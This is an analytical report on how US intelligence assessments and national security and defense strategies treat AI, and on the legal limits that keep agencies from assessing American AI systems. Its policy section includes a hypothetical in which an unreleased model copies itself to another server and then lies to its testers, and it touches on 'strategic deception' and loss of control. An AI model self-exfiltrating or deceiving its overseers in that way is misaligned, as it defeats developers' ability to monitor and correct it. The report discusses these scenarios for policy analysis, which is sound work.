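The report's section on cyber threats does not mention AI, but Gabbard predicted in her testimony that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats by making both attackers and defenders faster. As an example, she cited an August 2025 operation in which "cyber actors used an AI tool" to extort organizations with stolen data. The victims were foreign or international bodies in government, health care and emergency services, and religious institutions. She did not name the tool or the attackers.

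The tool was almost certainly Claude Code, a program from the American company Anthropic that uses its Claude models to write and run software. Anthropic (2025) announced in August that it had stopped "a sophisticated cybercriminal" who had used the program to steal personal data and demand money for it. The criminal had targeted at least 17 organizations, and Anthropic listed the same four kinds of victim as Gabbard did. According to The Japan Times (2025), the stolen records included medical and financial information, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. The newspaper reported on 28 August that the attacks had taken place within the past month, so some may have occurred in July.

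ODNI has not named Claude in any version of the statement, so the identification rests on the match in date, method and victims. Anthropic also told the press that it knew of no precedent for the case.

Defense One, a news site that covers the US military, called the operation "a China-run data-extortion operation" in *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). No version of Gabbard's statement supports this, and neither does Anthropic's description of a lone cybercriminal. The error may come from another case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The report's contents page lists a study of a "Chinese threat actor" who used Claude, but that study is separate from the one on data extortion and begins fourteen pages later.

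The counting rule puts Gabbard's example in the adversary frame because a criminal used AI to do harm. Claude did what its user wanted, so the case is not misalignment. A listener who heard only "an AI tool" could easily have imagined a Chinese model or something from a criminal marketplace, but Claude is a commercial American product. The case was Gabbard's only concrete example of AI in a cyberattack, and Anthropic had already published it almost seven months earlier.

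### What outside readers praised and missed

Defense One wrote that the agencies had treated AI "far more prominently" than in 2024 and 2025. AI now has its own heading, ahead of the military, space and cyber sections, but the 2024 assessment had more passages about it. Defense One also singled out the passage on autonomy as a special warning about warfare, although the agencies applied it to intelligence analysis and cyber operations as well.

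Montgomery and Yang (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praised the section on technology in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right* for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers for adversary operations" and for linking them to the defense of critical infrastructure. They also criticized the agencies for hedging about specific cyber operations that adversaries already had under way. Their praise fits the passage on quantum computing and encryption fairly well, but it is generous to the pages on AI, where the agencies name no adversary operation. Gabbard's testimony on cyber threats is closer to what Montgomery and Yang describe.

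The share of AI passages that frame AI as a race grew from a quarter in 2025 to four of nine in 2026. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, saw a "structural shift" toward treating technology as geopolitical competition, but "structural" seems too strong for a difference of two passages. The agencies had already written about winners, followers and China's goal for 2030 in the two previous reports.

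The most substantial criticism came from Defense One, which found no meaningful mention of AI's role in election interference, disinformation or the spread of autocracy, either in the report or at the Senate hearing. The report's full text supports this. The word "disinformation" appears once, in a list of Russian methods that does not include AI. The agencies did not discuss foreign interference in American elections, although congressional elections were due in November. In the section on terrorism, they described extremists' short online videos at some length without mentioning AI. Defense One recalled that two years earlier, CIA Director William Burns had told Congress that militants in the Arabian Peninsula were using AI to make videos meant to inspire attacks by individuals.

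Defense One reported the omission alongside the Trump administration's wider retreat from efforts to counter misinformation, including the closure of a State Department office. The administration's politics may have played a part, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the same administration released the 2025 report. In that report, the agencies predicted that China would use AI-assisted influence operations more regularly, but a year later they did not tell Congress whether it had.

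## Why intelligence agencies rarely assess American AI systems

None of the threat assessments from 2024 to 2026 contains a clear warning about an American AI system. Legal limits on domestic intelligence work explain this only in part. Congress has limited what the CIA may do at home, and a presidential order limits what every agency may collect about Americans and American companies. But agencies may still use what a company publishes or hands over, and the statute that requires the Annual Threat Assessment does not exclude American systems. Custom, secrecy and the memory of past spying on Americans probably explain much of what the law does not.

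### What Congress asked for

Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the assessment. As now codified, it directs the DNI to assess "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States". That wording is not limited to foreign threats, so it includes threats that arise within the United States.

Congress could ask about American AI under existing law. The U.S. Code section *Annual reports on worldwide threats* allows the intelligence and armed services committees to call the heads of other intelligence agencies to testify with the Director of National Intelligence. Witnesses can save anything that would expose intelligence sources and methods for a closed hearing right after the open one.

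The agencies have read their task more narrowly. In the foreword to the 2025 assessment, ODNI promised to warn of "threats of all types", but its summary of those threats began with "a diverse set of foreign actors". The report covers events inside the United States when they have a foreign or cross-border link. It mentions an Afghan national arrested for planning an election day attack in the name of the Islamic State, and "U.S.-based human traffickers" in a passage on transnational crime. If an American company's model misbehaves in the company's own data center, the incident has no such link.

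### What counts as intelligence

The agencies' narrower reading is based on the definitions in the National Security Act of 1947. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), foreign intelligence means information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or about international terrorism. Counterintelligence covers information and activities that protect against international terrorism and against spying, sabotage and assassination by or on behalf of foreigners.

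An AI model built in California that deceives its developers fits neither definition. If Russian agents had tampered with its training data, the tampering would fall under counterintelligence, but any assessment would then be about Russian sabotage rather than the model.

The wider term "national intelligence" covers all intelligence, gathered inside or outside the country, that concerns more than one agency. It must involve threats to the country, its people or their property; the building, spread or use of weapons of mass destruction; or "any other matter" that affects national or homeland security. Congress adopted this definition in 2004, in the reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The earlier definition left out the FBI's counterintelligence and law enforcement work unless agreed procedures or the Act itself provided otherwise.

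A dangerous American model could easily meet the second half of this test. A model that taught an amateur to make a pathogen would bear on weapons of mass destruction, and one that broke into hospital networks would threaten people and property. Either would concern the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

But the definition covers "all intelligence" that meets the test, so the information must already count as intelligence. The Act provides only that intelligence "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. If that list is complete, national intelligence is just the foreign material in those two categories that has wider relevance, and information about the Californian model doesn't qualify. If the list only gives examples, that information could qualify.

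Congress used "means" when it defined foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which suggests that it chose "includes" in the definition of intelligence to leave room for more. But it also used "includes" for the list of agencies in the intelligence community, which looks complete because it ends with a procedure for adding others. It is therefore arguable that the mandate excludes American AI, but the text does not establish it.

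Even on the broad reading, the definition does not authorize anyone to collect information. Agencies get that power from other statutes and from the President.

### The CIA and internal security

The clearest statutory limit applies to the CIA. Under the U.S. Code (2020), its Director has "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions", a rule the intelligence community repeats on its website in *Central Intelligence Agency*. The CIA therefore cannot force a developer to hand over a model, and it cannot run a program to protect the country from dangerous domestic software.

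It is less certain that the rule would stop a CIA analyst from writing a paper about an American model from public sources. The Act's general definitions do not explain what an internal security function is. The *Legal Analysis* of the Rockefeller Commission, which investigated the CIA's domestic activities for President Ford in 1975, concluded that all of the agency's functions "must relate in some way to foreign intelligence". On that view, the paper would need a foreign angle, such as a comparison with Chinese models or the risk that a foreign intelligence service might steal the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which anyone needs to run it).

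Another statutory limit protects speech. The table of contents of the *National Security Act of 1947* (U.S. Congress, 1947) lists a prohibition on collecting and keeping information about US persons because of activities that the First Amendment protects, so an agency could not open a file on an AI researcher merely for publishing criticism of the government's AI policy. The Act also provides for annual reports on the "domestic activities of the intelligence community", so Congress evidently expects the agencies to do some domestic work.

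### American companies as US persons

Intelligence agencies' detailed rules on Americans come from *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush revised in 2008. One of its stated goals is to protect the country from "foreign security threats", which is narrower than the statutory definition of national intelligence.

The order defines US persons to include citizens, permanent residents, associations made up mostly of such people, and companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls the company. The large American AI developers qualify. The American subsidiary of a private Chinese company would too, unless the Chinese government directed and controlled it.

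The list does not include AI models, and the order predates the systems now in question. An agency could argue that facts about a model's behavior concern software, not a person. That argument is weak for an unreleased model, because the agency could hardly learn how the model behaves without also learning what the company was doing with it.

Agencies may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Those procedures can cover ten kinds of information. Four of them matter most for AI:

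- Agencies may use information that is publicly available, or that the person or company agrees to provide.
- They may collect foreign intelligence and counterintelligence about companies. Inside the United States, however, agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence in order to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.
- They may collect information needed to protect the safety of people or organizations.
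- They may keep information they come across incidentally if it suggests that someone has broken the law.

The order's safety category includes the targets, victims and hostages of international terrorists but is not limited to them. A lawyer could try to argue that it covers a model that was helping to plan a poisoning. Even then, the agency would have to follow the limits on methods. The CIA may not conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States except for training, testing and countermeasures. Only the FBI may search property there without consent, with narrow exceptions for the military and the CIA. An officer who joined an American laboratory on behalf of an intelligence agency would normally have to disclose that connection to the laboratory's officials.

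The public-information category is the simplest route, and it covers a lot of material. American developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what went wrong. An intelligence analyst may read these and share summaries of them. The rules on US persons did not stop Gabbard from citing the extortion case in her 2026 testimony, although the tool was almost certainly American.

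The limits on American AI thus differ a great deal in force, and different people could change them.

| Limit | Source | Effect on work about American AI | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internal security functions for the CIA | Statute | CIA cannot police or subpoena a developer | Congress |
| Ban on files based on protected speech | Statute | Agencies cannot track researchers for their opinions | Congress |
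| Rules on US persons | Executive order | Little secret collection on developers; public or volunteered information allowed | President |
| Focus on foreign actors | Custom | Threat assessments omit hazards with no foreign link | DNI |
| Secrecy of test results | Classification and confidentiality terms | Agencies may know things they cannot publish | President, agencies, sometimes the company |
| Fear of domestic spying | Past scandals | Analysts may avoid lawful work as well | Nobody, by order |

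The lower rows are harder to document than the upper ones because an agency has no reason to announce that it dropped a subject out of caution, and outsiders cannot see what it classified.

### One behavior, two laboratories

Suppose a company in Shanghai and a company in San Francisco each discover during an internal test that an unreleased model copied itself to another server the company rents, then gave the testers a false account of what it did. Neither company discloses this publicly.

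The Shanghai company is a foreign organization, so information about its model's behavior is foreign intelligence. The CIA could recruit one of its engineers, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could read its messages. NSPM-11 orders agencies to collect intelligence on foreign AI. Analysts could write a classified report, and the DNI could describe the incident in the next threat assessment after removing anything that would identify the source. If one of the engineers were an American citizen, the rules on US persons would still protect information about him.

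The San Francisco company is a US person and the test is a domestic activity, so the CIA and NSA could not spy on the company to find out what happened. The FBI could investigate if it suspected a crime or a foreign agent, but the model used a server that the company had rented, so there may be no crime. The government would probably learn of the incident only if the company or one of its employees disclosed it.

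Once the company had disclosed it, the two cases would be much more alike. Analysts could use a published account, compare the model with foreign ones and send the result to the President. On the broad reading of "intelligence", the DNI could also include it in the annual report to Congress.

| | Shanghai | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Secret collection by the CIA or NSA | Allowed | Not allowed for this purpose |
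| FBI investigation | Possible if there is a link to the United States | Possible with suspicion of a crime or a foreign agent |
| Use of the company's published account | Allowed | Allowed |
| Classified analysis | Allowed | Probably allowed from public or volunteered information |
| Mention in the public threat assessment | Allowed, if sources stay protected | Not forbidden by section 617, but against custom |

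The agencies might also learn of the American incident by intercepting a foreign service's report of it. If Chinese spies had penetrated the San Francisco company and reported the test to Beijing, the NSA could lawfully intercept their report, because it would be evidence of what a foreign government was doing. The intercept would contain incidental information about an American company, so the NSA would have to follow the procedures for US persons to share it.

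The legal category also changes when the software moves abroad. If Chinese hackers stole the San Francisco model and ran it in Shanghai, its tendency to copy itself and lie about doing so would become a foreign capability, and the CIA and NSA could freely collect intelligence on it.

### Who can examine an American model

Several federal bodies can examine American AI systems under current law. Most need the developer's cooperation if the model is not yet public.

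The main arrangement dates from 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

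An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it two weeks before the signing after industry complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Defense One also reported that the new order forbids agencies to require licenses for AI products, but the order's text is weaker. It provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or approval, and it doesn't affect any power an agency may have under another law.

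The arrangement puts an intelligence agency in charge of judging American models. This is compatible with the 1981 order because the companies consent, and agencies may use information that a US person agrees to provide. The arrangement still leaves out much of what AI safety researchers worry about. The tests measure hacking ability, so a model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days are also tied to a planned release, so a model that a company kept for its own use, such as the one in the San Francisco example, might never reach the NSA.

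Evaluation results may also stay secret. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that developers might get limited insight into how the government evaluates their models, because the order provides for sharing results with them only "as appropriate". Neither Congress nor the DNI has a stated role in the process, although the order allows officials to coordinate with other agencies.

| Body | Authority | What it can do | Must the company consent? |
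|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Criminal law; intelligence powers under the 1981 order | Investigate hacking, theft of models or foreign agents | No, if it has a warrant or other legal process |
| Department of Homeland Security | 1981 order; June 2026 order | Analyze open sources; help set up the cyber tests and share defensive tools | Yes, for access to unreleased models |
| NSA | June 2026 order; its role in protecting national security systems | Test cyber capabilities and designate covered models | Yes |
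| Energy Department | 1981 order | Lend scientific expertise to intelligence agencies; analyze open sources | Yes, for access to unreleased models |
| CAISI | Its place in the Commerce Department; agreements with developers | Test models before and after release | Yes, for access to unreleased models |

The FBI is the only body in the table that can compel access, and it needs legal grounds to do so. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. That instruction fits a criminal who directs an AI agent to break into a bank's computers much better than it fits an agent that does so without instructions, because prosecutors normally have to prove what a person intended.

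The NSA also runs an AI Security Center, set up in 2023 as part of its cybersecurity work, which differs from its spying. Under the 1981 order, the NSA's director is also the national manager for the security of the government's most sensitive computer systems, and that job covers flaws in American models that run on them. The Biden administration gave the center testing duties in NSM-25, which is no longer in force.

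CAISI, which grew out of the AI Safety Institute and is housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is not an intelligence agency. The statutory list of the intelligence community does not include any part of the Commerce Department, though the President can add new elements. CAISI can therefore study American models without raising the question of domestic spying, but it has no duty to contribute to the threat assessment. The June order does not name CAISI, but the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the NIST director, is one of the officials the agencies must consult.

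The 1981 order allows intelligence agencies to provide equipment, technical knowledge and expert staff to any department, but the lending agency's general counsel must approve each loan of staff. With that approval, an NSA specialist could test a model alongside CAISI's staff.

Released models are much easier to examine than unreleased ones. Any agency can open an account and question a public chatbot, and a few weeks of this could provide enough evidence for a paragraph in the threat assessment.

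### The case for keeping the limit

Civil liberties groups have the longest record of defending limits on domestic intelligence, partly because of the Rockefeller Commission's investigation. Its report has chapters on the CIA's interception of mail and on Operation CHAOS, which began as a search for foreign influence on protests against the Vietnam War and left the CIA with files on thousands of Americans. This history matters for AI because analysts could always claim to be looking for foreign influence in an American laboratory.

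Aftergood (2008), in *A New Executive Order on Intelligence Activities*, reported that the American Civil Liberties Union objected when Bush revised the 1981 order, saying he had weakened protections against domestic spying. ODNI's civil liberties office disputed this for US persons in its *CLPO Information Paper on 2008 Revision to EO 12333*. The office wrote that the categories of permitted information and the limits on techniques inside the United States had not changed, with the sole exception of a new rule on sharing signals intelligence. It was describing the text of the rules, whereas critics have also doubted whether agencies follow them.

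Steven Aftergood, a longtime critic of government secrecy, expressed that doubt in a question quoted on the Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC) *Executive Order 12333* page: "If they deviated from their own rules, how would it be discovered?" EPIC also points out that the NSA used the order to justify intercepting unencrypted data between Google and Yahoo data centers. The order gives nobody a right to sue the government for breaking it.

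These critics wrote about surveillance of people and their communications. They did not discuss AI developers, but the same concerns easily apply. A company that runs a popular chatbot holds the private conversations of millions of people, so an agency with broad access to its systems could read far more than test results. An administration in a public quarrel with a developer might also be tempted to call its models a threat.

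Another argument is that the intelligence agencies lack the expertise. They are good at working out what foreign governments want to hide, but judging whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not intend, requires technical experiments. The government has struggled to hire technical staff in general. Defense One reported that the Tech Force, a program launched in December 2025 to recruit cyber talent, had taken on ten people by late May. The NSA probably has the expertise to assess models' hacking abilities, but that expertise does not extend to judging misalignment.

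The expertise argument favors giving the work to CAISI. It does not show that nobody should do it.

### The case that there is a gap

The argument for assessing American systems starts from DNI Gabbard's statement to Congress that it would be critical for people to remain in control of machines that might violate Americans' interests. Many of the most capable models are American, so agencies that leave out American systems cannot tell Congress whether people remain in control. They might describe loss of control in a weak Chinese model in detail while omitting it in a stronger American one.

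Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, has endorsed part of this argument. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), he proposed that the Pentagon study how very advanced AI could cause "acute national security risks or crises" and look for gaps in its own authority to respond. He did not propose that intelligence agencies spy on American companies. The White House similarly acknowledged in its June order that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations", and it gave the NSA a part in assessing them.

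Congress has pushed the agencies to look beyond hostile actors before. In *House Report 116-565*, the U.S. House intelligence committee wanted them to attend to "non-traditional threats, like climate change and global pandemics". The report accompanied the House version of the authorization bill for fiscal year 2021, the same year as section 617, and that bill also required a yearly briefing on worldwide threats. This is evidence that at least one of the committees behind the mandate did not think every threat had to come from a hostile actor.

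The seriousness of this gap depends on what developers leave out of their disclosures. If companies publish most of what they find, or share it with CAISI and the NSA, the government already has the information and lacks only an office assigned to report on it. Congress could fix that without relaxing the rules on US persons by asking the DNI or CAISI for an annual assessment of American models based on public and volunteered information.

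A report based on public documents would miss companies' worst findings if the companies hid them. Secret collection might uncover those findings, but it carries the risks that the Rockefeller Commission and EPIC warn about. A law requiring developers to report serious incidents would be less intrusive, and the reports could go to a civilian agency. Defenders of the current limit have good reasons to oppose secret collection on American companies, but those reasons do not apply to an analyst reading a system card.

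### Attempts to widen the remit

Harrigan's amendment of 16 June 2026 to the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027 is the most relevant recent proposal in Congress, but it would have changed less than some of its wording suggests. It would have amended section 238 of the fiscal year 2019 defense act, which governs the Pentagon's AI activities, and left the definitions in the National Security Act, the rules on US persons and section 617 as they are.

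The amendment would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Harrigan defines as systems that match or exceed human experts across many fields, including hacking, persuasion and self-improvement.

An instruction to define tiers of AGI includes the phrases "model autonomy" and "strategic deception". Strategic deception presumably means that a model misleads people in pursuit of a goal, which would make it one of the few references to misalignment in a defense bill. The Pentagon would use the definitions to set procurement and strategy, and to "inform intelligence collection requirements", the lists of what the government wants its spies to find out.

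Since the rules on collection would stay the same, those lists would mostly cover foreign models. An agency could collect evidence of strategic deception in a Chinese system, but the amendment would give it no new right to collect it on an American one. The amendment's "dedicated analytical cell" would also focus on foreign AI, monitoring the progress of China and other adversaries, keeping a classified database of Chinese military AI programs and writing classified assessments at least once a year.

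American developers come up elsewhere in the text. The Pentagon would have to:

- review the safety frameworks that developers publish, along with relevant classified documents
- run exercises on crises that AGI could cause, and plan how to coordinate with developers and the owners of large computing clusters
- draw up ways to protect model weights from theft
- assess whether the Department should build AGI itself in a secure, centralized project
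- teach generals, admirals and senior civilians about AI safety, alignment and control

The crisis exercises come closest to treating American AI systems as a hazard in themselves, because a crisis in them would not need an enemy. The staffing rules suggest that Harrigan shares the doubts about expertise. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and some would spend 90 days or more at AI companies. Annual reports would go to the armed services committees, and their classified annexes would focus on China.

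It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. It was not among the five that Harrigan won in the House Armed Services Committee. The committee voted on the bill on 4 June, twelve days before the date on the AI text, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*. Harrigan's own account of his successes that night mentioned repairs, nuclear power, Chinese optical fiber and ammunition. House Republicans (2026) announced in July that the full House had passed the bill, but this does not show that the bill included the AI text. Even if the House approved the text, it would still need the Senate's agreement and the President's signature.

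The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported in May, has sections on the responsibilities of Homeland Security's intelligence office, the NSA's role in signals intelligence, and procedures for sharing nonpublic information about US persons. The section headings do not mention AI, but changes to any of these rules could still widen or narrow what agencies may do with information about an American developer.

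## The National Security Strategies of 2017, 2022 and 2025

The legal limits on the intelligence agencies do not apply to the National Security Strategy, so the President can freely discuss an American company's software in it. Even so, the 2017 and 2022 strategies contain no sentence that treats an American AI system as a possible source of harm. The best-known AI passage in the 2025 strategy is about American technology and standards leading the world.

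### 2017: a technology to lead in

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) describes a contest with three sets of rivals: China and Russia, Iran and North Korea, and organizations such as jihadist groups and drug cartels. It mentions AI in three passages across 55 pages.

| Page | Subject | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | AI as one of eight technologies to prioritize in order to keep the American advantage | Race |
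| 34 | Competitors combining personal and commercial data with AI-based analysis | Adversary |
| 35 | China using AI to rate its citizens' loyalty | Adversary |

The race passage is in a section on research and innovation. AI comes last in the list of eight technologies, after encryption, gene editing, nanotechnology and others, but it is the only one with its own sentence. The White House wrote that AI was progressing rapidly, "from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons". Mistakes by either can kill people, but the White House cited them only as examples of fast progress.

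*Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018), an article in the military technology trade publication C4ISRNET, took the passage to mean that AI had "officially become a national priority", but said the administration's plans for it were unclear. The point about unclear plans is easier to defend than the claim about priority, since the strategy prioritized seven other technologies alongside AI. The section ends with four "priority actions" on tracking scientific trends, recruiting talent, working with private companies and fielding inventions quickly, and none of them mentions AI.

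Both passages about adversaries are in a section on propaganda and influence. The White House expected risks to grow as competitors used AI to analyze personal and commercial data, some of it hacked from American companies and agencies, together with their own intelligence. A rival could use the results to choose which Americans to target with which message, although the White House did not say this explicitly.

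The 2017 strategy gave China as an example, stating as fact, without citing evidence, that the country used AI to rate its citizens' loyalty and that the ratings affected "jobs and more". The people harmed are Chinese, so the passage describes repression more than a direct threat to the United States, but it still presents the risk as a rival government using AI to do harm.

The counting rule excludes some passages that were probably about AI. The White House wrote in the chapter on military power that advances in "computing, autonomy, and manufacturing" were already changing how the United States fights. In the section on innovation, it wanted agencies to adopt an approach that "rewards rapid fielding and risk taking". That advice belongs to the race frame when applied to AI.

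In other fields, the White House discussed harm that no enemy causes. It warned that biological threats could come from an attack, an accident or a natural outbreak, and promised to help make laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens safer. It also acknowledged that the designers of the internet, which it called "an American invention", had not made security a major consideration, and it wanted the builders of the next generation of digital infrastructure to include protection from the start. The White House applied this lesson to networks, where it was concerned about hackers exploiting a weak design, and not to AI, though AI was an obvious candidate.

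### 2022: trustworthy AI and shared rules

President Biden's *National Security Strategy* (2022) has three passages on AI. It is dated 12 October, about seven weeks before ChatGPT was released.

| Page | Subject | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Investment in "trusted artificial intelligence" for the military | Race |
| 33 | AI among the technologies to promote with allies | No risk named |
| 33 | Work with the European Union on "trustworthy artificial intelligence" | Race; hazard, owner not stated |

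The military passage lists AI with cyber and space applications, missile defense and quantum systems. The White House wanted new capabilities on the battlefield "in a timely manner" and planned to work with allies to protect a shared technological edge, so the passage frames AI as a race. It also says that emerging technologies "pose novel threats" to the United States and its allies. These threats presumably come from enemies' weapons, since the subject there is how technology changes warfare, but another reader might count them as a hazard with no clear source.

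The promise of "trusted" AI is the strategy's closest acknowledgment that American military AI could go wrong, since it implies that AI can also be untrusted. But the White House did not define the word, which has at least two meanings in defense policy. It can mean that commanders can rely on a system to work as intended, or that no foreign power has tampered with it. Only the first meaning concerns a fault in the American system itself. The 2017 strategy used the word in roughly the second sense when it complained about rivals gaining access to "trusted foundries", the factories that make sensitive chips.

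"Trustworthy" is similarly vague in the passage on Europe. It appears in a list of subjects for the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, along with chip supplies, disinformation, export controls and the misuse of technology that threatens "security and human rights". The White House did not specify who might misuse the technology or whose AI might be untrustworthy. The table counts this as a hazard with no stated owner, which is generous because misuse is a separate item in the list. The paragraph also has the race frame because it includes a promise to strengthen American and allied leadership in technology.

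The other passage on page 33 does not present AI as part of a race, but only because it mentions competition and AI in separate paragraphs. The section on technology opens by calling technology "central to today's geopolitical competition". AI first appears in the next paragraph, in a list of "foundational technologies" that the United States will promote with its allies. That paragraph warns about countries using economic warfare to coerce others, but it mentions no danger from AI or from falling behind in it.

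The zero for the adversary frame is misleading for a similar reason. Two paragraphs after listing AI as a foundational technology, the White House wrote that competitors must not be able to exploit "foundational American and allied technologies" to undermine security, and it planned to tighten export controls and investment screening in response. These technologies plainly include AI, but the paragraph does not name it, so the rule leaves the paragraph out. The rule leaves out the promises to oppose commercial spyware and "digital authoritarianism" for the same reason.

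The sentence that comes closest to describing a hazard from the United States' own systems also doesn't mention AI. At the end of the section, the White House promised to work toward technology that strengthens democracy instead of weakening it, and to respect human rights when building, using and regulating it. The promise covers "all that we do", so it applies to American technology too, but it does not describe a system that fails or acts against its makers' wishes.

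The third part of the 2022 strategy separates competition with China and Russia from "shared challenges", such as climate change, pandemics and food shortages, which can hurt every country whether or not anyone intends harm. The White House called climate change "the existential challenge of our time" and discussed "deliberate and accidental biological risks" together. It placed AI in a third group, on international rules for technology, cyberspace and trade, where the main concerns were fair competition, common standards and the values built into technology. An accident with an advanced AI system would have fitted much better among the shared challenges, but in October 2022 few officials in any government were publicly discussing such an accident.

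### The 2017 and 2022 tallies

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs that mention AI | 3 | 3 |
| Adversary | 2 | 0 |
| Race | 1 | 2 |
| Own-system hazard | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard, owner not stated | 0 | 1 |
| No risk named | 0 | 1 |

Three passages are too few to show a trend, and the two adversary passages in 2017 are neighboring paragraphs on the same subject. The zeros for own-system hazards are more reliable, since neither strategy mentions misalignment or loss of control, even indirectly.

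The full strategies have more in common than the table suggests. In *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time*, Skinner, Chin and Yoo (2023) used quantitative text analysis and their knowledge of American foreign policy to compare Biden's strategy with earlier ones. They found that managing competition between great powers was a constant theme of recent strategies, and that concerns often persisted or changed only gradually between Democratic and Republican presidents. The White House similarly wrote in the 2022 strategy that competition with major autocratic powers had bipartisan support.

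That continuity helps explain why both documents treated AI mainly as a field for the United States to lead. The parties differed more over how to lead. In 2017, the White House emphasized speed, private companies and protection from theft, and it considered restricting visas for some foreign science students. In 2022, it emphasized allies and common standards, and it wanted to attract more scientists from abroad. Talk of trustworthy AI came with the 2022 approach, because governments that write standards together have to agree on what makes a system good.

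### 2025: American standards for the world

In the strategy published in December 2025, President Trump listed five things the United States wants from the world, which he counted among its core interests. Four concern regions: a stable Western Hemisphere, a free and open Indo-Pacific, a secure Europe, and a Middle East that no hostile power dominates. The fifth is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward".

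The 2025 strategy treats AI as a race to get other countries to build on American technology instead of a rival's. Standards matter because a government that builds its hospitals or ministries around one country's AI will find it expensive to switch. Biden's 2022 strategy also connected standards with competition, but it had the United States writing them with allies, whereas the 2025 strategy calls for other countries to adopt American ones.

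AI also comes up in passages on energy, military research and the Middle East:

- Cheap and plentiful energy should help the United States keep its advantage in technologies such as AI. Developers need a great deal of electricity to train and run large models, so this is a race passage.
- AI belongs to a group of fields, with quantum computing and autonomous systems, that will decide the future of military power. The United States should invest in research to preserve its lead, which also makes this a race passage.
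- The Gulf states gave their support to American AI during Trump's visit in May 2025. The passage treats this as a diplomatic success and mentions no danger from the technology.
- The Middle East will attract more investment in industries beyond oil and gas, including AI. This passage names no risk either.

None of these passages presents an American AI system as a possible source of harm. They also omit the qualifiers "trusted" and "trustworthy" from the 2022 strategy, although those words committed the Biden administration to very little. The passages come from particular parts of the strategy, so they can't be used to count how often such language appears in the whole document.

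Readers have disagreed about how much the 2025 strategy says about AI. Some think its idea of national power includes AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a commentary criticizing the strategy for leaving out the promise of AI.

The first reading is right that AI is part of what the administration means by strength, since the 2025 strategy names it among the country's core interests and among the fields that will decide military power. But the commentary is right that these passages do little to explain AI's benefits. They mostly include it as an item in a list, without describing what it might do for a doctor, a factory or a soldier. The 2022 strategy went further, promising new medicines, healthier food and energy without fossil fuels, though from technology in general rather than AI specifically. The 2025 passages describe AI as an advantage to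 hold, and leave out most of its promise as well as its hazards.

The administration had less need to explain AI in the 2025 strategy because it had published the AI Action Plan five months earlier. Someone who read only the strategy would underestimate the administration's interest in AI.

### What later documents took from the 2025 strategy

The 2025 strategy puts borders and the Western Hemisphere first, and the 2026 threat assessment, which Gabbard told senators followed the strategy's priorities, opens with the homeland. But the agencies had already opened their March 2025 assessment with cartels and terrorists, nine months before the strategy came out. The strategy probably confirmed an order that the administration already preferred.

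The 2025 strategy's influence on the assessment's treatment of AI is harder to trace. The strategy lists migration, rights, burden-sharing with allies, peace agreements and economic security as its priorities, with no separate heading for technology, but the agencies gave technology its own part of the assessment. That part covers AI and quantum computing, which both appear in Trump's sentence on standards, so the sentence may have influenced the agencies' choice of subjects.

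The agencies call for people to keep control of machines, but the strategy's passages on standards, energy, military research and the Gulf include no such call. The agencies could therefore raise a hazard that the President had not listed among his aims. The Pentagon's 2026 defense strategy is tied more closely to those aims.

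## The defense strategies and the Pentagon's AI strategies

Pentagon officials write about AI failures in their own terms, such as reliability, testing, "unintended engagements" and human judgment over the use of force. These terms appear mostly in the Pentagon's AI strategies and a directive on autonomous weapons, and rarely in the National Defense Strategies, the latest of which mentions AI only once.

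### Three defense strategies

The discussion of AI in the 2018 defense strategy fits the race frame. The Pentagon listed AI among the technologies it would need to win future wars, and promised to invest broadly in military uses of autonomy, AI and machine learning. It also warned that rivals and non-state groups could get the same commercial technology, which might erode the American advantage.

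In the 2022 strategy, the Pentagon similarly planned to follow commercial developers quickly in "trusted" AI and autonomy, and to reform itself so that data, software and AI would reach the troops sooner. Both plans address the danger of slow adoption, so they are also race passages. "Trusted" is as ambiguous here as in Biden's security strategy of the same month.

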